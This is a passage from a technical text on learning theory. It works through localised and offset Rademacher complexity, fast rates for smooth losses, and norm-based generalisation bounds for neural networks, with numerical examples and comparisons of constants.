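Other versions bring the factor 2 on the training risk closer to 1 but make the other constants larger. For 0–1 losses with VC dimension d, r* is of order d ln(n/d)/n. The constants are so large that in the example with r* = 1/n, the localised complexity term is 0.14 at 10,000 examples, while the ordinary bound 2/√n is 0.02. The localised term is smaller only above about 500,000 examples.

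The proof replaces McDiarmid's inequality with Talagrand's concentration inequality, whose confidence term depends on the variance. If every loss in the class has variance at most r, this term is √(2r ln(1/δ)/n) plus a part of order 1/n. A loss in [0, 1] has variance at most its mean, so bounding the risk also bounds the variance. With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.024 at r = 1 and 0.0024 at r = 0.01.

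To cover the whole class, the proof cuts it into slices by risk, with each slice's upper limit four times the previous one. It divides the losses in each slice by the ratio of that limit to r, which brings their variances down to at most r. Since ψ is sub-root, quadrupling the limit at most doubles ψ, so after the division the bound on each slice's contribution is at most half the previous one. The contributions add up to at most 5ψ(r), however many slices there are.

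If even the best predictor f* makes errors, the variance of its loss does not go to zero. The proof then uses the excess losses ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f*(x), y) and assumes the Bernstein condition, that the mean square of the excess loss is at most a constant c times its mean. The squared loss satisfies this condition if F is convex and all predictions and labels lie in [−1, 1]. The excess loss is then (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y), and its second factor is at most 4 in absolute value. Since F is convex, the mean of (f − f*)² is at most the excess risk, so the condition holds with c = 16.

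### The theorem for smooth losses

Localisation still requires a bound on the local complexity, which can be as hard to find as the original answer. Srebro and colleagues derive one from the ordinary complexity of F and the smoothness of the loss. From here on, let R be the worst-case Rademacher complexity Rₙᵐᵃˣ(F), with the absolute value in its definition, and let b be the largest difference between two values of the loss for the same label. For a non-negative β-smooth loss, with probability at least 1 − δ,

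L(f̂) ≤ L* + C·[ √L*·( √β (ln n)^1.5 R + √(b ln(1/δ)/n) ) + β(ln n)³R² + b ln(1/δ)/n ],

where C is a numerical constant. Without the logarithms and the confidence terms, the excess risk is of order

βR² + √(βL*)·R.

Neither the class nor the loss has to be convex. The conference version is titled *Smoothness, Low Noise and Fast Rates*, where "low noise" means a small L*.

For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs of norm at most 1, R is at most B/√n, and the order becomes βB²/n + √(βB²L*/n). With β = B = 1 and a million examples, this is 0.000001 if L* = 0 and about 0.0001 if L* = 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the Lipschitz rate. Srebro and colleagues call such rates "optimistic" because they depend on the hope that L* is small. The 1/n rate also holds for any L* if the risk is compared with (1 + a)L* instead of L*, where a > 0. Up to logarithms, L(f̂) is at most (1 + a)L* plus a term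 of order (1 + 1/a)βR². For a = 0.01, the comparison is with a risk 1% above the best, and the factor 1 + 1/a is 101.

The theorem also improves the margin bounds. Replacing the straight section of the ramp loss with half a period of a cosine removes the kinks and gives a smooth loss with β = π²/(2γ²), or about 4.9/γ². With this loss, the complexity term in the bound on the error rate changes from order R/γ to order R²/γ², up to logarithms, if few training examples have margins below γ. In the earlier example with R = 0.1 and γ = 1, it changes from 0.2 to 0.01 before constants. PAC-Bayes methods had already produced such bounds for linear predictors, and the smooth ramp extends them to any class with a known Rademacher complexity.

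### From complexity to covers and back

The main lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses of all predictors with training risk at most r. The bound is 21√(6βr)·(ln 64n)^1.5·R. The contraction lemma would give G·R, so apart from the logarithms, the main lemma replaces the steepest slope G with a slope of order √(βr). Contraction cannot prove this, because a predictor with a small average loss may still have a large loss, and hence a steep slope, on a few examples. The proof therefore uses covering numbers.

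The proof starts from Dudley's integral for the losses, and the self-bounding property links their covers to covers of the predictors. Since the slope of √φ is φ′/(2√φ), it is at most √β in absolute value, and √φ(t) and √φ(u) differ by at most √β|t − u|. Multiplying by √φ(t) + √φ(u) and squaring gives

(φ(t) − φ(u))² ≤ 2β(φ(t) + φ(u))(t − u)².

Srebro and colleagues get a 6 in place of the 2, using a different argument. If two predictors have training risk at most r and their outputs differ by at most ε on every example, averaging the inequality shows that their losses are within 2√(βr)·ε in the L2 distance. The outputs must be close on every example, not just on average, because the factor φ(t) + φ(u) can be large exactly where the outputs differ most. So the proof needs covers of the predictors in the L∞ distance.

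It obtains these from the fat-shattering dimension, which is at most 4nR²/ε² at every scale ε above R. The entropy of the predictors is then of order nR²/ε² up to a logarithm, so the integrand in Dudley's bound is of order R/ε up to the square root of that logarithm. Integrating 1/ε from R upwards gives a factor of ln n, and the square root gives a factor of √(ln n), so the exponent is 1.5.

Setting the lemma's bound equal to r and solving gives the fixed point

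r* = 2646·β·(ln 64n)³·R².

A localisation theorem from Olivier Bousquet's doctoral thesis then yields, for every f in F,

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 109r* + 48b ln(1/δ)/n + √( L̂(f)·(9r* + 4b ln(1/δ)/n) ).

In *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues state the result for the squared loss with (ln n)⁴ instead of (ln n)³ and note that any exponent above 3 is enough.

### Why the theorem uses the worst case

The Lipschitz bound holds with the Rademacher complexity on the actual sample. The proof for smooth losses uses the fat-shattering dimension, which depends on every set of points in the input space. The proof bounds this dimension by the complexity on a sample that repeats the shattered points many times, and that sample may be very different from the data.

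A small example shows that the expected complexity cannot simply take the place of the worst case. Suppose the input is zero except with probability one in a million, when it is a fixed vector of norm 1,000. All labels are 0, and the weights have norm at most 1. About 99% of samples of 10,000 examples contain only zeros, so every predictor has a training risk of zero. The weight vector that points along the rare input has a population risk of 0.001 under the absolute loss, but of 1 under the squared loss. The expected complexity is about 0.001, which is enough for the absolute loss. For the squared loss, βR² would be 0.000002, far below the true risk of 1. The worst-case complexity is about 8, which makes βR² about 128. (Here the theorem's confidence term would be large enough by itself, since b is a million.)

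Srebro and colleagues cite a stronger result by Foygel and Srebro on filling in the missing entries of a matrix. If the observed entries are a uniform random sample, a limit on the matrix's trace norm (the sum of its singular values) gives a well-behaved expected complexity but no meaningful guarantee for the squared loss. Srebro and colleagues suspect that the expected or empirical complexity would be enough if the loss were Lipschitz or bounded as well as smooth.

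Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, obtain faster rates with the expected complexity in a narrower setting. Their learner receives a combination of predictors from other tasks and adds a linear correction, with a penalty on the size of the correction. If the combination already has a small risk on the new task, the penalty keeps the correction small, and the gap between training and population risk shrinks like 1/n until n is of the order of one over the combination's risk. The correction and the gap are both zero if the combination is perfect, and the rate returns to 1/√n if it is useless. A worst-case complexity would not show this effect, because it does not depend on how well the given predictors fit the actual distribution.

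### Which losses and classes allow 1/n

A loss is λ-strongly convex if its slope increases by at least λ times the increase in the prediction. The squared loss is strongly convex with λ = 2. The logistic loss is smooth but not strongly convex, because it flattens out for large margins. Srebro and colleagues compare three kinds of loss for classes of finite dimension d and for classes whose complexity is at most B/√n regardless of dimension. The table gives the order of the excess risk of f̂, omitting logarithmic factors.

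| Loss | Dimension d, predictions in [−1, 1] | Complexity at most B/√n |
|---|---|---|
| G-Lipschitz | dG/n + √(dGL*/n) | GB/√n |
| β-smooth | dβ/n + √(dβL*/n) | βB²/n + √(βB²L*/n) |
| β-smooth and λ-strongly convex | (β/λ)·dβ/n | βB²/n + √(βB²L*/n) |

In finite dimension, a Lipschitz loss allows the rate 1/n when L* = 0, as with the million lines, so smoothness does not improve the rate, but for norm-bounded classes it is essential. In one example, the input is one of 2n equally likely coordinate directions, and the label for each direction is plus or minus 1/√(2n), with signs unknown to the learner. The linear predictor whose weights equal these labels has norm 1 and makes no errors, so L* = 0. (Srebro and colleagues use labels ±1/√n, for which the perfect predictor's norm is slightly too large.) A sample of n examples leaves at least half the directions unseen, and the learner can only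 guess their signs. Its absolute loss on these directions averages at least 1/√(2n), so its risk is at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 for 10,000 examples.

Under the squared loss, an error of 0.007 on an unseen direction adds only 0.00005 to the loss, and the lower limit on the risk falls to 1/(4n), or 0.000025.

Strong convexity removes the term with L* in finite dimension, but not for norm-bounded classes. Suppose the labels of the coordinate directions also contain normal noise with standard deviation σ, so that L* = σ² under the squared loss. Estimating d separate averages from n examples gives an excess risk of about σ²d/n. With d = √n/σ directions, this is σ/√n, which equals √(L*/n). For σ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, there are 1,000 directions with about ten examples each, and the excess risk is about 0.001.

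In this example the dimension grows with the sample. When the dimension is fixed, both columns of the table apply, and the smaller bound is the useful one. Suppose a linear regression has d = 10,000 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the true weights have norm 1, and the inputs have a mean squared norm of 1. Leaving out constants, the excess risk of regression with a well-chosen penalty on the weights is at most the smaller of 1/n + σ/√n and dσ²/n. Up to about 100 examples, the 1/n term dominates the first bound. From there to about a million, the bound falls only like 1/√n. Above a million, dσ²/n is smaller, so the rate is 1/n again.

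### The constants

A bound's size at a given n depends on its constants as well as its rate, and the constants in the theorem on smooth losses are very large. With β = 1, R² = 1/n and n = 1,000,000, ln(64n) is 17.97, its cube is about 5,810, and r* is 2646 × 5,810/1,000,000, or about 15.4. For a predictor with zero training risk, the theorem multiplies r* by 109, so the bound is about 1,680. The Lipschitz bound 2/√n for a loss with G = 1 is 0.002 at the same n.

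The two bounds are equal when √n = 144,207·(ln 64n)³, which happens at n ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰, far more examples than any dataset contains. The smooth bound falls below 1 only at about 5.4 billion examples, where 2/√n is already 0.00003. Because of the logarithm, going from one million to four million examples divides the smooth bound by 3.2 instead of 4. Srebro and colleagues state that the constant C is below 100,000, but their proof gives at least 109 × 2646, or about 288,000.

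These numbers come from the method of proof. For a convex loss and linear predictors, Srebro and colleagues also analyse stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and then averages the successive weight vectors. For inputs of norm at most 1, its expected excess risk is at most

4βB²/n + 2√(βB²L*/n),

with no logarithm. At a million examples with β = B = 1 and L* = 0, this is 0.000004, and it is below 2/√n for every n above 4. The step size depends on an upper bound on L*, which the learner has to know. The guarantee covers only the averaged weights, whereas the theorem covers every predictor in F, including those from non-convex classes such as neural networks. For linear predictors and Gaussian data, uniform bounds with sharp constants also exist.

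The lower-bound examples show that the difference between the 1/n and 1/√n rates is real. But the 2010 theorem is unsuitable for computing a bound for a particular dataset, because its constants and logarithms multiply to about 1.7 billion at a million examples. A paper that cites its rate "up to constants and logarithms" may be leaving out a factor of that size.

### Offset Rademacher complexity

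For the squared loss, a different definition of complexity makes the fixed-point equation unnecessary. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, subtract a quadratic penalty inside the supremum. For a class H and a constant c > 0, the offset Rademacher complexity is

E_σ [ sup_{h∈H} (1/n) Σᵢ ( σᵢh(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)² ) ].

Functions with larger outputs can match the signs σᵢ better, but their penalty is also larger, so the supremum is reached near zero without any explicit restriction. Suppose H contains all multiples s·h of one function h with outputs ±1, and let a be the average of σᵢh(xᵢ), which is typically of size 1/√n. The best multiple maximises s·a − c·s², and the maximum is a²/(4c). Its mean is 1/(4cn), so the penalty improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n.

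For linear predictors in d dimensions with unbounded weights, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is infinite. If the inputs span all d dimensions, the offset complexity is exactly d/(4cn), which is 0.0025 for d = 100, c = 1 and 10,000 examples. This is the d/n rate of least squares.

The penalty comes from the geometry of the squared loss. If F is convex and f̂ minimises the training risk, then for every other h in F,

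L̂(h) − L̂(f̂) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ ( f̂(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ) )².

For the best predictor f*, this inequality means that f̂ can be far from f* only if it fits the training data much better than f* does. Liang and colleagues combine the inequality with symmetrisation to show that the expected excess risk is at most a constant times the offset complexity of a somewhat enlarged class of differences f − f*. The constant depends on the largest prediction and the largest error. For a non-convex class, their learner first minimises the training risk over F, then minimises it again over the line segments that join this first solution to the members of F. The inequality then holds with an extra factor of 1/18 on the right. A high-probability version of the bound allows unbounded predictions, provided no function in the class has a much smaller mean square on the sample than in the population.

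For a finite class of N output vectors, the offset complexity is at most ln N/(2cn). The proof follows that of Massart's lemma with t = 2c, which makes the penalty cancel the term that grows with the length of the vectors. For a million rules and 10,000 examples with c = 1, this bound is 0.0007, compared with 0.053 from Massart's lemma.

For infinite classes, Liang and colleagues cover the class at one scale γ, apply the finite-class bound to the cover, and use Dudley's integral only below γ. If the entropy grows like ε⁻ᵖ with p below 2, the resulting bound is of order n^(−2/(2+p)). For Lipschitz functions of one measurement, where p = 1, this bound is 0.0001 for a million examples, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 from Dudley's integral alone. For norm-bounded linear predictors, where p = 2, the rate is 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the lower bound for noisy labels.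 Liang and colleagues also prove that no learning method can have an excess risk much below the offset complexity for every distribution, so offset complexity reflects the difficulty of the regression problem itself.

### Rates that adapt to the problem

The classical fixed point gives loose bounds for rich classes. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, observe that for losses of range 1 the classical analysis gives an excess risk bound of order √(L*r*) when L* is above r*. This treats ψ(r) as growing like √r from r* to L*, which is correct for classes with a fixed number of parameters, but ψ grows more slowly for richer classes.

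Suppose ψ(r) = r^(1/4)/√n. The fixed point is then n^(−2/3), so the classical localised bound is √L*·n^(−1/3). With L* = 0.01, this is 0.001 at a million examples, the same as the ordinary bound ψ(1) = 1/√n. At a trillion examples it is 0.00001, ten times the ordinary bound. Xu and Zeevi obtain a bound of order ψ(L*), which is about 0.0003 at a million examples and 0.0000003 at a trillion.

Their proof is shorter than the classical one. They cut the class into slices, doubling the limit on the mean squared excess loss from one slice to the next, and apply a union bound over the slices. The number of slices is only logarithmic, so its effect on the confidence term is of order ln ln n. Each predictor gets a gap bound that matches its own slice, whereas the classical proof reduces all the slices to a single number, r*.

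Xu and Zeevi also replace L* by the variance of the best predictor's loss, which can be much smaller. If the loss is always 0.3, for example, its variance is zero. Minimising the training risk cannot achieve this variance-dependent rate in general. In an example they cite, the best predictor's loss has zero variance and a rate of (ln n)/n is possible, but the excess risk of the training-risk minimiser shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Their method estimates L* from half of the data. On the other half, it minimises the training risk plus a penalty that grows with the mean squared distance between the losses and this estimate. The learner needs to know the range of the loss and a computable ψ, such as Dudley's integral.

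## Neural networks with bounded weights

The complexity of a linear predictor depends on the norm of its weights and not on their number, which is why a million weights did no harm in the earlier example. Neural networks partly share this property. Consider a network with D weight matrices and one output,

f(x) = W_D [ W_{D−1} [ … [W₁x]₊ … ]₊ ]₊,

where [z]₊ = max(0, z) is the ReLU, applied to each entry, and each hidden layer has up to m units. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked whether limits on the size of the weights can bound the complexity of such networks even if the width is infinite. The question matters in practice because training often keeps weights small, for example through weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

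For any c ≥ 0, [cz]₊ = c[z]₊, so doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. A sensible bound therefore depends on the product of the layers' norms. Suppose the Frobenius norm ‖W_k‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W_k, is at most B_k for each layer k, and let P = B₁ × … × B_D.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Write g(x) for the vector that enters layer D−1, and W for that layer's weight matrix. For fixed signs, the best last layer has norm B_D and points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢ[W g(xᵢ)]₊, just as for linear predictors. The supremum is therefore B_D times the length of this vector. Its j-th entry depends only on wⱼ, the weights into unit j. The ReLU lets us take the factor ‖wⱼ‖ outside, so the squared length is

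Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² ( Σᵢ σᵢ[uⱼ·g(xᵢ)]₊ )², with uⱼ = wⱼ/‖wⱼ‖.

The ‖wⱼ‖² add up to at most B_{D−1}², so the sum is largest when a single unit has all the weight. The number of units then no longer matters, and what remains is

B_D B_{D−1} · E sup | Σᵢ σᵢ[u·g(xᵢ)]₊ |,

with the supremum over all u of norm at most 1 and all g. Dropping the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, because the sum and its negative have the same expected supremum. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, which leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer. Repeating this for all D−1 hidden layers gives

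R̂(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) · P · √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) / n.

With P = 10 and 10,000 inputs of norm 1, the bound is 0.1 for a linear predictor, 1.6 for a five-layer network and 51 for a ten-layer network. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives the corresponding capacity, the square of the complexity, as proportional to (1/γ²) ∏ₖ 4‖W_k‖_F², where γ is the margin.

The width does not appear in this formula, but the norms can grow with it. An identity matrix with 1,000 rows only copies its input, yet its Frobenius norm is about 31.6, so two such layers multiply P by 1,000.

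The choice of norm also determines whether a size-independent bound exists. If we limit only the Euclidean norm of the weights into each unit, Neyshabur and colleagues get an extra factor of √m per hidden layer of width m, and they show that this dependence on width is real for networks with three or more layers. We can replace one unit with m copies of itself and add a unit that averages the copies. The function stays the same and no copy has larger incoming weights than the original, but the averaging unit has m weights of 1/m, whose norm is only 1/√m. With enough copies, the product of the norms can be as small as we like, so a limit on it gives no guarantee. This construction fails for the Frobenius norm, because the m copies raise their layer's norm by a factor of √m.

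Limiting the overall norm of the weights leads to an exponential dependence on depth, and Neyshabur and colleagues again prove a lower bound of the same kind. Doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2ᴰ, so a modest increase in the overall norm allows a very large increase in P. However, the lower bound does not account for the additional factor of 2^(D−1) in the peeling bound.

### Spectral norms and matrix covers

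The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it is 1 for an identity matrix of any size. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that uses this product and a correction factor in place of the product of Frobenius norms.

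Let s_k be the spectral norm of W_k. Choose a reference matrix M_k before seeing the data, and let b_k be the sum, over the units in layer k, of the Euclidean norm of the unit's row in W_k − M_k. The reference can be zero, or the identity for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The spectral complexity is

S = s₁ s₂ … s_D · ( Σ_k (b_k/s_k)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every margin threshold γ > 0, the error rate is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus two terms of order S√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)/(γn) and √(ln(1/δ)/n), ignoring logarithms of n and the width.

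The proof builds a cover of the whole network, starting with covers of single layers. Maurey's sampling argument for linear predictors also works for a matrix if we sample single entries. Suppose the squared norms of a layer's n input vectors add up to r². We measure error by the square root of the sum of squared errors over all examples. The layer has an entropy of about (b²r²/ε²) ln(2m²) at accuracy ε. Using the Frobenius norm in place of b would add a factor of the dimension.

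The next step combines the layers. An error in layer k grows by at most s_{k+1} … s_D on its way to the output. The inputs that reach layer k are at most s₁ … s_{k−1} times as large as the original ones. If layer k may add e_k to the final error, its entropy is therefore about

(s₁ … s_D)² · (b_k/s_k)² · Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖² · ln(2m²) / e_k².

The size of the network's cover is the product of the numbers of choices in each layer, so the layers' entropies add. For a fixed total error ε = Σ_k e_k, the total entropy is smallest when each e_k is proportional to (b_k/s_k)^(2/3). The minimum is S²·Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²·ln(2m²)/ε², and this optimisation produces the unusual exponents in S.

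An entropy of order 1/ε² is the case p = 2 of Dudley's integral, where the integral adds a factor of ln n. The ramp loss contributes a factor of 1/γ. The bound has no explicit dependence on the number of labels K, because the cover approximates the whole vector of scores at once. Analysing one score at a time adds a factor of √K.

Only logarithms of the width and depth appear explicitly, but b_k usually grows with the width. Nagarajan shows this by rewriting the bound with a factor of D√m in front. For example, ten matrices with 1,000 rows and columns and independent normal entries of variance 1/1,000 each have s ≈ 2 and, with a reference of zero, b ≈ 1,000. The product of the spectral norms is 1,024 and the correction factor is about 15,800. For 10,000 inputs of norm 1 and γ = 1, the complexity term is about 160,000 before logarithms. If the reference matrices are instead these random matrices,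 and training moves each unit's incoming weights by a distance of 0.01, b falls to 10 and the term to about 1,600, which is still vacuous.

Bartlett and colleagues used the theorem to compare learning problems rather than to compute a guarantee. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the ten-class photo collection CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms tracked the difference between test and training error, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after that difference had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed this growth. When divided by the bound's complexity term, the margins were largest for the handwritten digits of MNIST, smaller for CIFAR-10 and smaller still for random labels. CIFAR-100, a similar photo collection with 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10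 with random labels. The experiments support using the spectral complexity to rank tasks for one architecture, although a quantity that ranks tasks correctly can still be thousands of times too large as a bound.

### Reducing the dependence on depth

In the peeling argument, every hidden layer doubles the bound. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed most of this growth by peeling inside an exponential, the device that also proves Massart's lemma. Let r = √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²). By Jensen's inequality, n·R̂(F) is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the expected value of exp(λ × supremum), for any λ > 0. Each absolute value still costs a factor of 2, because exp(λ|s|) ≤ exp(λs) + exp(−λs). But the factors now stand inside the logarithm, so they add up:

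n·R̂(F) ≤ (1/λ) [ (D−1) ln 2 + ln E exp( λP‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖ ) ].

The norm ‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖ has a mean of at most r, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2‖xᵢ‖. The calculation behind McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the last logarithm by λPr + λ²P²r²/2. The best choice of λ gives

R̂(F) ≤ ( 1 + √(2(D−1) ln 2) ) · P·r / n.

For ten layers, the factor in front falls from 512 to 4.5. In the example with P = 10 and 10,000 inputs, the complexity bound falls from 51 to 0.45. The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms, which usually grows exponentially with depth.

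Golowich and colleagues also removed the depth factor by assuming a lower bound on the product of the spectral norms. *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) outlines the argument, which bounds the complexity of the whole network by that of its first r layers (r now counts layers). If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than that of the spectral norms, then at least one of the first r layers has nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, so it is close to a rank-one matrix. Replacing it with a rank-one matrix turns all later layers into a function of a single number. The first r layers have complexity of order P√(r/n), and the replacement adds an error of order P/√r, up to logarithms. The best r is about √n, which gives a bound of order P/n^(1/4). This is smaller than P√(D/n) only if the network has more than about √n layers, which is 100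 layers for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the bound while keeping the faster rate. It replaces the depth D under the square root with a sum that has one term per layer. Each term is the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, divided by the corresponding product of Frobenius norms. If every layer's Frobenius norm is twice its spectral norm, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the sum stays below 2 at any depth. With the numerical constant of 15, the factor is at most about 21. The factor of Golowich and colleagues reaches that value at about 300 layers.

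The product of norms cannot be removed from the bounds. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, limit the sum of the absolute weights into each unit and let P be the product of the layers' limits. For networks with D layers and inputs with d measurements in [−B, B], the theorem of Golowich and colleagues gives a complexity of at most (BP/√n)·√(2(D + ln d)). The lower bound is Ps/(2√2·√n), where s is the largest root-mean-square value of any single measurement. It holds because z = [z]₊ − [−z]₊, so two ReLU units can reproduce a measurement. Output weights of P/2 and −P/2 use the whole limit, so the class contains each measurement multiplied by P/2. For ten layers, 784 measurements and s = B, the upper bound is about 16 times the lower bound.

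Replacing Frobenius norms by spectral norms without any correction is possible but requires an extremely large number of examples. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) considers predictors that apply a Lipschitz function to the vector Wx, where W can be any size but has Frobenius norm at most B. It proves upper and lower bounds showing that the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is 2 to a power of order B²/ε², up to logarithms in the exponent. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1 this is about 10³⁰, before constants in the exponent. From the upper bound, the paper derives a size-independent guarantee for deep networks that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others.

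### Path norm and distance from initialisation

For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ[wⱼ·x]₊, the path norm is Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. Doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves the path norm unchanged but can change the product ‖v‖·‖W‖_F, which is never smaller than the path norm. If we move ‖wⱼ‖ outside the ReLU, the network becomes a weighted vote over units whose incoming weights have norm 1, and the path norm is the total absolute weight of the votes. The earlier result on votes then shows that networks with path norm at most B have Rademacher complexity at most (2B/n)√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²), for any number of units.

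Training usually starts from random weights, whose overall norm can be large, and often moves them only a little. Since the starting point doesn't depend on the data, a hypothesis class can consist of all networks within some distance of it. The table compares four quantities that appear in bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Its entries are for a network in which each of the m hidden units starts with incoming weights of norm √2, every output weight is 1/√m, and training moves each unit's incoming weights by a distance of 1/√m, so the whole matrix moves a Frobenius distance of 1.

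| Quantity | Appears in the bound of | 64 units | 262,144 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖v‖·‖W‖_F | Golowich and colleagues | 11 | 724 |
| Σⱼ \|vⱼ\|‖wⱼ‖ | Neyshabur and colleagues | 11 | 724 |
| ‖v‖·Σⱼ ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ | Bartlett and colleagues | 8 | 512 |
| Σⱼ \|vⱼ\|‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ | Lei and Xie (2026) | 1 | 1 |

Here wⱼ⁰ is the initial value of wⱼ. For 13,007 inputs of norm 1, each bound multiplies its quantity by 1/√n = 0.0088, so 724 becomes 6.3 even before including constants.

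Proving a bound with the last quantity is hard because the ReLU's scaling property does not hold for the difference [wⱼ·x]₊ − [wⱼ⁰·x]₊. Earlier bounds based on distance from the initial weights had a factor or an extra term of order √m, or measured that distance by the Frobenius norm. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* avoided any dependence on width but required a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU.

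### Lei and Xie's bound for shallow networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved the bound in April 2026. It covers networks with one hidden layer and any Lipschitz activation function h. For one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1, let F contain all networks with ‖v‖ ≤ B_V and ‖W − W⁰‖_F ≤ B_W, and let κ be the largest value of Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ in F. Then

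R̂(F) ≤ (B_V/n)·√( Σᵢⱼ h(wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)² ) + (κ/n)·[ (2+√5)·√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) + c·√‖Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ‖ ].

The norm in the last square root is the spectral norm, which is at most Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖² and smaller if the inputs point in many directions. The factor c grows like √(ln m), and with κ = B_W B_V it rises only from about 7.8 at 64 units to 11.5 at 262,144 units.

The term with h(wⱼ⁰·xᵢ) is the part of the complexity that comes from choosing output weights for the untrained hidden layer. It does not increase with the width m if the variance of the initial weights shrinks like 1/m. If the variance depends only on the number of inputs, the term grows like √m.

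For the rest, the proof separates units that moved by at most a small distance t from those that moved further. The units that moved less contribute at most √(5m)·t·B_V·√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)/n. Choosing t = κ/(√m·B_V) cancels the √m and leaves the √5 in the theorem. For the other units, the proof divides each unit's change in output by the distance it moved. The distances, multiplied by the output weights, add up to at most κ. The proof then groups the possible weights of each unit into shells around the starting point, each with an outer radius twice its inner radius. Within one shell the distance varies by at most a factor of 2, so the contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the divided changes by 2√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)/n. Combining the shells of all m units introduces only the logarithm in c.

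The lower bound applies to ReLU networks with one output. If r₀ is the norm of the smallest initial weight vector and B_W ≥ r₀, then

R̂(F) ≥ (B_W − r₀)·B_V·√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) / (4√2·n) + (B_V/(2√2·n))·√( Σᵢⱼ [wⱼ⁰·xᵢ]₊² ).

The lower bound holds because F contains every network with only one active unit and weights of norm up to B_W − r₀, and also every network with the initial hidden layer. The two bounds match up to a constant factor according to the abstract, but up to a logarithm according to the text. The logarithm disappears only if the inputs are spread over enough directions. With 262,144 units and B_W much larger than r₀, the parts of the two bounds that depend on B_W differ by a factor of 24 to 90.

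To get a guarantee for a trained network, Lei and Xie apply the theorem to every combination of whole-number limits on ‖W − W⁰‖_F, ‖v‖ and κ, and divide δ among the combinations. The resulting bound on the gap therefore holds for all weights at once, with each norm rounded up. The part of the bound that contains κ is at most about 0.28(κ + 1) for 262,144 units and 13,007 inputs of norm 1.

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000). They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ units on MNIST and up to 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The largest network had about 270 million weights, or about 20,000 per training image. They stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through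 the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10.

They then computed their bound and earlier ones with all constants included. Only theirs stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The path norm measured from the initial weights was far smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with width.

"Below 1" refers to the bound on the generalisation gap for the ramp loss with a margin of 1. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and any smaller bound is informative. Bounding the error rate requires adding the training ramp loss to the gap bound, so a gap bound of 0.6 would not show that the network does better than guessing, which has an error rate of 0.5 on two equally common classes.

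The conditions were also favourable, with shallow networks, binary tasks and early stopping that kept the weights close to their starting point. If a network were trained until it fit every example with a large margin, its weights would move further and κ would grow. Within these limits, the experiment shows that a uniform bound need not become vacuous just because a network has thousands of times more weights than examples. Lei and Xie leave the extension to deep networks as an open question.

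### Depth in 2026

Two other papers from 2026 study depth, without using the distance from initialisation. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extend the path norm to any number of layers. Their class at depth 1 contains linear functions with bounded weights. The class at each further depth contains all weighted votes over activated functions from the previous one, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, together with the limits of such votes. These classes have unlimited width. For the ReLU, inputs with d measurements and a constant C that depends on the limits on the inputs and the first layer, the worst-case complexity is at most

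2C·√( (D ln 2 + ln(d+1)) / n ).

With 784 measurements and 10,000 examples, this is 0.074C for ten layers and 0.17C for a hundred. The bound also applies to weight decay, because a ReLU network whose squared weights sum to at most D belongs to the class, provided the weights into each first-layer unit have norm at most 1. If the squared weights sum to 2D instead, the path norm can be as large as 2^(D/2), or 32 for ten layers.

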